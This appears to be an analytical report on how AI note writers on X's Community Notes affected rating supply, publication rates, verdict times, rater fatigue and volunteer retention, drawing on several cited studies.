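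*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) compares the second half of 2025 with the first half of 2026, which leaves out the newest notes. The number of notes grew by 59%, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Volunteers therefore gave about as many ratings in total as before (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03 times as many), spread over more notes.

Counting ratings by when people gave them also shows that the supply has hardly changed since AI writers arrived. Nudo and colleagues counted about 184 million ratings by 2 December 2025, and *Fact-check?* counted 235 million by 1 October 2026, so volunteers gave about 5.2 million a month between those dates. That is close to the 5.3 million a month in R Street's data for September to March. The table's figure for 2026 is lower because it leaves out some ratings, probably those on notes that writers later deleted. The larger drop, between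 2024 and 2025, came mostly before AI writers arrived.

### Whose notes lost ratings

The average number of ratings per note can fall without any existing note losing ratings if new notes attract few, and this accounts for most of the change. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of notes, which received 22% of ratings. If volunteers gave 5.2 million ratings a month, its notes averaged about 26 ratings each, and all other notes averaged about 65.

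Human-written notes had averaged 81 ratings each between September and March. If other writers' notes had still averaged 81 in June, the average for all notes would have been about 59, but it was about 49. So roughly 22 ratings of the 32-rating fall from 81 to 49 reflect the arrival of notes that few people rated, and 10 reflect a drop in ratings on other writers' notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found an average of 75.6 for human-written notes between February and early May, which fits a gradual decline, though these figures come from different samples.

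Notes that defend a post provide a cleaner test, because AI writers can't submit them and so can't have lowered their average. That average fell by a third, from 78.5 ratings per note in 2025 to 52.4 in 2026, so notes written by people must have received fewer ratings too.

The loss hardly matters for a heavily rated note. Under X's formula, a drop from 81 ratings to 65 raises the average support the note needs only from 0.44 to 0.46. Most notes get far fewer ratings, though. The median human-written note in spring had 23 raters, and losing a fifth of them would raise the average support it needs from 0.56 to 0.60.

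Differences between languages suggest how many notes go unpublished for lack of ratings. *Two Fault Lines* found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek figure to 11.68%. On that estimate, a shortage of ratings keeps Greek readers from seeing about a third of the notes they would otherwise see. The true loss is probably smaller, because publication brings a note more ratings, and the adjustment treats those extra ratings as a cause of publication.

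Miller and colleagues found that 54% of waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings, but this doesn't show when the shortage began. The figure covers four weeks in June 2026, and nobody has published the same count for the months before AI writers started. Such a count would be easy to make from X's public data, and it would be more informative than any average because in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to be published.

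### More published notes, but fewer by people

If ratings were diluted in the full sense, fewer notes would gather enough of them to be published, but X is publishing many more. Miller and colleagues report an 86.0% increase in published notes between four-week averages about a year apart, based on each note's status on 21 September 2026. By then X had locked the older notes' statuses for about a year, but about half of the newer notes could still lose their published status. If a tenth of the newer published notes lost it, the increase would be 67%.

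The share of notes that X published was also low before it admitted AI writers. According to Truong and colleagues, it fell from a high of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find a broad decline from May 2024. AI writers can't have caused this fall, because it was over before X admitted them. A general shortage of ratings is also unlikely to have caused it, because notes from 2025 received more ratings each than notes from 2024. Laprevotte mentions that X tightened its rating thresholds, which may have contributed, and raters may also have disagreed more.

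A rough calculation suggests that AI writers may have helped bring the number of published notes back to about its 2024 level, but not much higher. Contributors wrote about 2,860 notes a day in 2024. At publication rates between 9% and 13%, X would have published between 260 and 370 of them. In R Street's data, X published about 170 human-written notes a day between September 2025 and March 2026. If the total was also about 170 a day at the start of September 2025, growth of 86% would bring it to roughly 320 a year later.

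The number of published notes written by people has fallen. Miller and colleagues' figures for June imply about 250 published notes a day, of which everyone other than the Community Writer contributed about 120. That is about 50 a day fewer than people alone contributed in the seven months to March. These other writers hadn't slowed down, as they were proposing about 2,060 notes a day, compared with about 1,920 a day from people in R Street's data.

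This is the best evidence that AI-written notes may be crowding out human-written ones, but it has two possible explanations. Ratings that would once have carried a person's note over the threshold may have gone to the Community Writer's notes instead, in which case readers lost a correction. Or the Community Writer may have reached the same posts first, so that raters saw no need for a second note and readers lost nothing. The Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where other writers also wrote notes, which fits the second explanation.

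Anyone with the public data could check this by looking only at posts that have no AI-written note. If people's notes on those posts also pass less often than they did in early 2025, dilution is the more likely cause. If they pass as often as before, the decline is mostly due to AI writers reaching the same posts first.

### Faster verdicts

R Street found that the median time from a note's submission to its first verdict fell from about 7.5 hours in September 2025 to about 5 hours in early 2026. AI-written notes at first took longer to reach one than human-written notes, but later caught up. R Street infers that raters had adapted to AI-written notes, and that adding more wouldn't necessarily slow the system down, at least at the volumes of that time.

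But this measure covers only the notes that reached a verdict, about 14% of the total, so a shortage of ratings can make the system look faster by leaving the slowest notes without a verdict. For example, if five notes get verdicts after 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 hours, the median is 6 hours. If the two slowest never get a verdict, the median drops to 4 hours.

X also changed the rules during those months. In November 2025 it began using the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes on fewer ratings and would have shortened the median time even if raters had behaved as before. The most recent notes add a smaller bias, because a tenth of verdicts took about 45 hours or longer, and only the quick verdicts had come in for notes submitted just before R Street downloaded the data.

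R Street projects that the median could fall below 5 hours within another six to twelve months. The projection extends a straight line through seven monthly points, and the first point for AI writers is based on only 93 notes, of which perhaps 20 had a verdict. A line that drops 2.5 hours in half a year would reach zero a year later. The data also stop in March, before the main surge in AI-written notes. It is still encouraging that X published a steady 17.5% to 20.2% of AI-written notes each month between October and February, even as their number grew rapidly.

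### Looking for fatigue

If raters are getting tired, individuals should be rating fewer notes, rating less carefully, or leaving. Researchers can track individual raters in the public data, as Alimohammadi and colleagues did for an earlier rule change. No one appears to have done this for the period since AI writers arrived, so the evidence on fatigue is indirect.

Active raters give an average of eight or nine ratings a month, but there is no matching figure for earlier years. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note by December 2024, 1,280,000 by December 2025 and 1,408,000 by June 2026. New arrivals therefore slowed from about 29,000 a month in 2025 to 21,000 a month in the first half of 2026. Since total ratings stayed level as the last 128,000 people joined, either existing members gave somewhat fewer ratings or the newcomers gave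 very few. Every volunteer project loses members over time, so this could be ordinary turnover.

Carelessness is harder to detect without knowing how long people spend on each rating. Careless raters might approve everything, which would raise the Helpful share of ratings both on notes that flag a post and on notes that defend one. The share rose on flagging notes, from 63.1% for notes written in 2025 to 67.1% for those written in 2026, the highest of any year, but it fell on defending notes, from 56.8% to 54.6%. Raters don't seem to be losing patience with unnecessary notes either. In every year since 2023, between 53% and 57% of Not Helpful ratings on flagging notes have included the "not needed" reason.

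None of this rules out fatigue among the most active raters, who see the most notes. *Two Fault Lines* reports that the top 1% of raters give 23.1% of all ratings, and a few thousand of them could cut back sharply before the drop was visible in the monthly total. X could test for fatigue by hiding AI-written notes from a random tenth of its raters for a month, then comparing how much the two groups rated other notes and what share of each came back.

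### Why writers leave

There is much better evidence about people who write notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half. Truong and colleagues cite a similar decline in the share still writing after six months, from 63% of those who started in early 2023 to 44% of those who started in late 2024. All these people started before X admitted AI writers, and nearly all of the decline had happened by then.

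The pool of writers also shrank during 2025. Indicator reported an 8.4% drop in monthly active authors, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. Community Notes has about 40,000 active authors a month, while Wikipedia has more than 250,000 active editors, so Community Notes has less room to lose people.

Authors may leave because X publishes so few notes. Those whose first note is published are more likely to write again, but this may be because they are better or keener writers. To account for this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared authors whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Luck largely determines which side of the threshold such a note falls on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

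The study had only each note's final score, and some notes that ended below the 0.40 threshold had been published for a while. The analysis therefore adjusted for whether X had ever published the note. It also dropped notes within 0.01 of the threshold, because X lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 without withdrawing the note.

About 69% of authors whose first note just missed the publication threshold wrote a second one. Having the first note published raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points (95% interval −3.3 to 23.5), so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a slight decrease. Two simpler versions of the analysis gave increases of 5.0 and 3.3 points, which weren't statistically significant either.

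Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the falling publication rate may be demotivating authors. Even if it is, most of the decline in retention probably has other causes. The publication rate fell by about 5 percentage points between March 2024 and May 2025, so about 5 in every 100 notes would once have been published but no longer were. If each of those reduced its author's chance of returning by 9.6 percentage points, retention would fall by about half a point, or a little over one point at the top of the interval. The share of authors still active after a year fell by nine points. The comparison is rough, because the two measures of retention differ and years of repeated failure may discourage people more than one early disappointment.

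### Whether raters need to see results

Miller and colleagues make a similar conjecture about raters, that seeing a note they rated go public keeps them involved. If so, AI writers could help keep raters involved, since a rating is more likely to go to a note that X publishes if the note is by the Community Writer than if it is by a top writer.

The study of authors comes closest to testing this idea, but its results are inconclusive even for authors, who have far more invested in a note than any one of its dozens of raters. The same method would work for raters. A researcher could take people whose first rating was on a note that narrowly passed or narrowly failed, and compare how many in each group rated again. The result could be more precise than the existing study's, because about 478,000 people joined Community Notes between December 2024 and June 2026, several times the 134,525 first-time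 authors in that study.

In May 2025, an accident briefly stopped all notes from appearing on X. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. More than half the usual number therefore kept contributing while nobody could see the results, though some may not have noticed the problem. Some of the others may have stopped because they no longer saw notes reminding them that the programme exists, rather than because they had lost heart.

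### Competition from Grok

Grok may have drawn people away from Community Notes before AI writers arrived. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper, which Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, that participation fell when X introduced the chatbot. According to Indicator, Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project participation without it. Three months is a short time to establish a trend, especially when interest in fact-checking rises and falls with the news.

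People who only want to know whether a post is true have little reason to wait for volunteers, because Grok is a convenient alternative. Indicator reports that users tagged Grok in 447,083 requests to check other people's posts between March and September 2025. In the *Fact-check?* sample from early 2026, it typically replied within a minute. When X published a note on one of those posts, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

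The timing also fits, since volunteers gave fewer ratings in 2025 than in 2024. But 2024 was also a year of major elections, and political posts attract a disproportionate share of ratings, so some decline was likely anyway. The two services also don't compete over every post, since nobody had proposed a note on 84.4% of the posts in the *Fact-check?* sample.

Grok also adds to the volunteers' work, because asking it a single question about a post can put that post in the AI writers' largest feed. A member who asks Grok about a post instead of rating a note on it may leave the other raters with one more note to judge.
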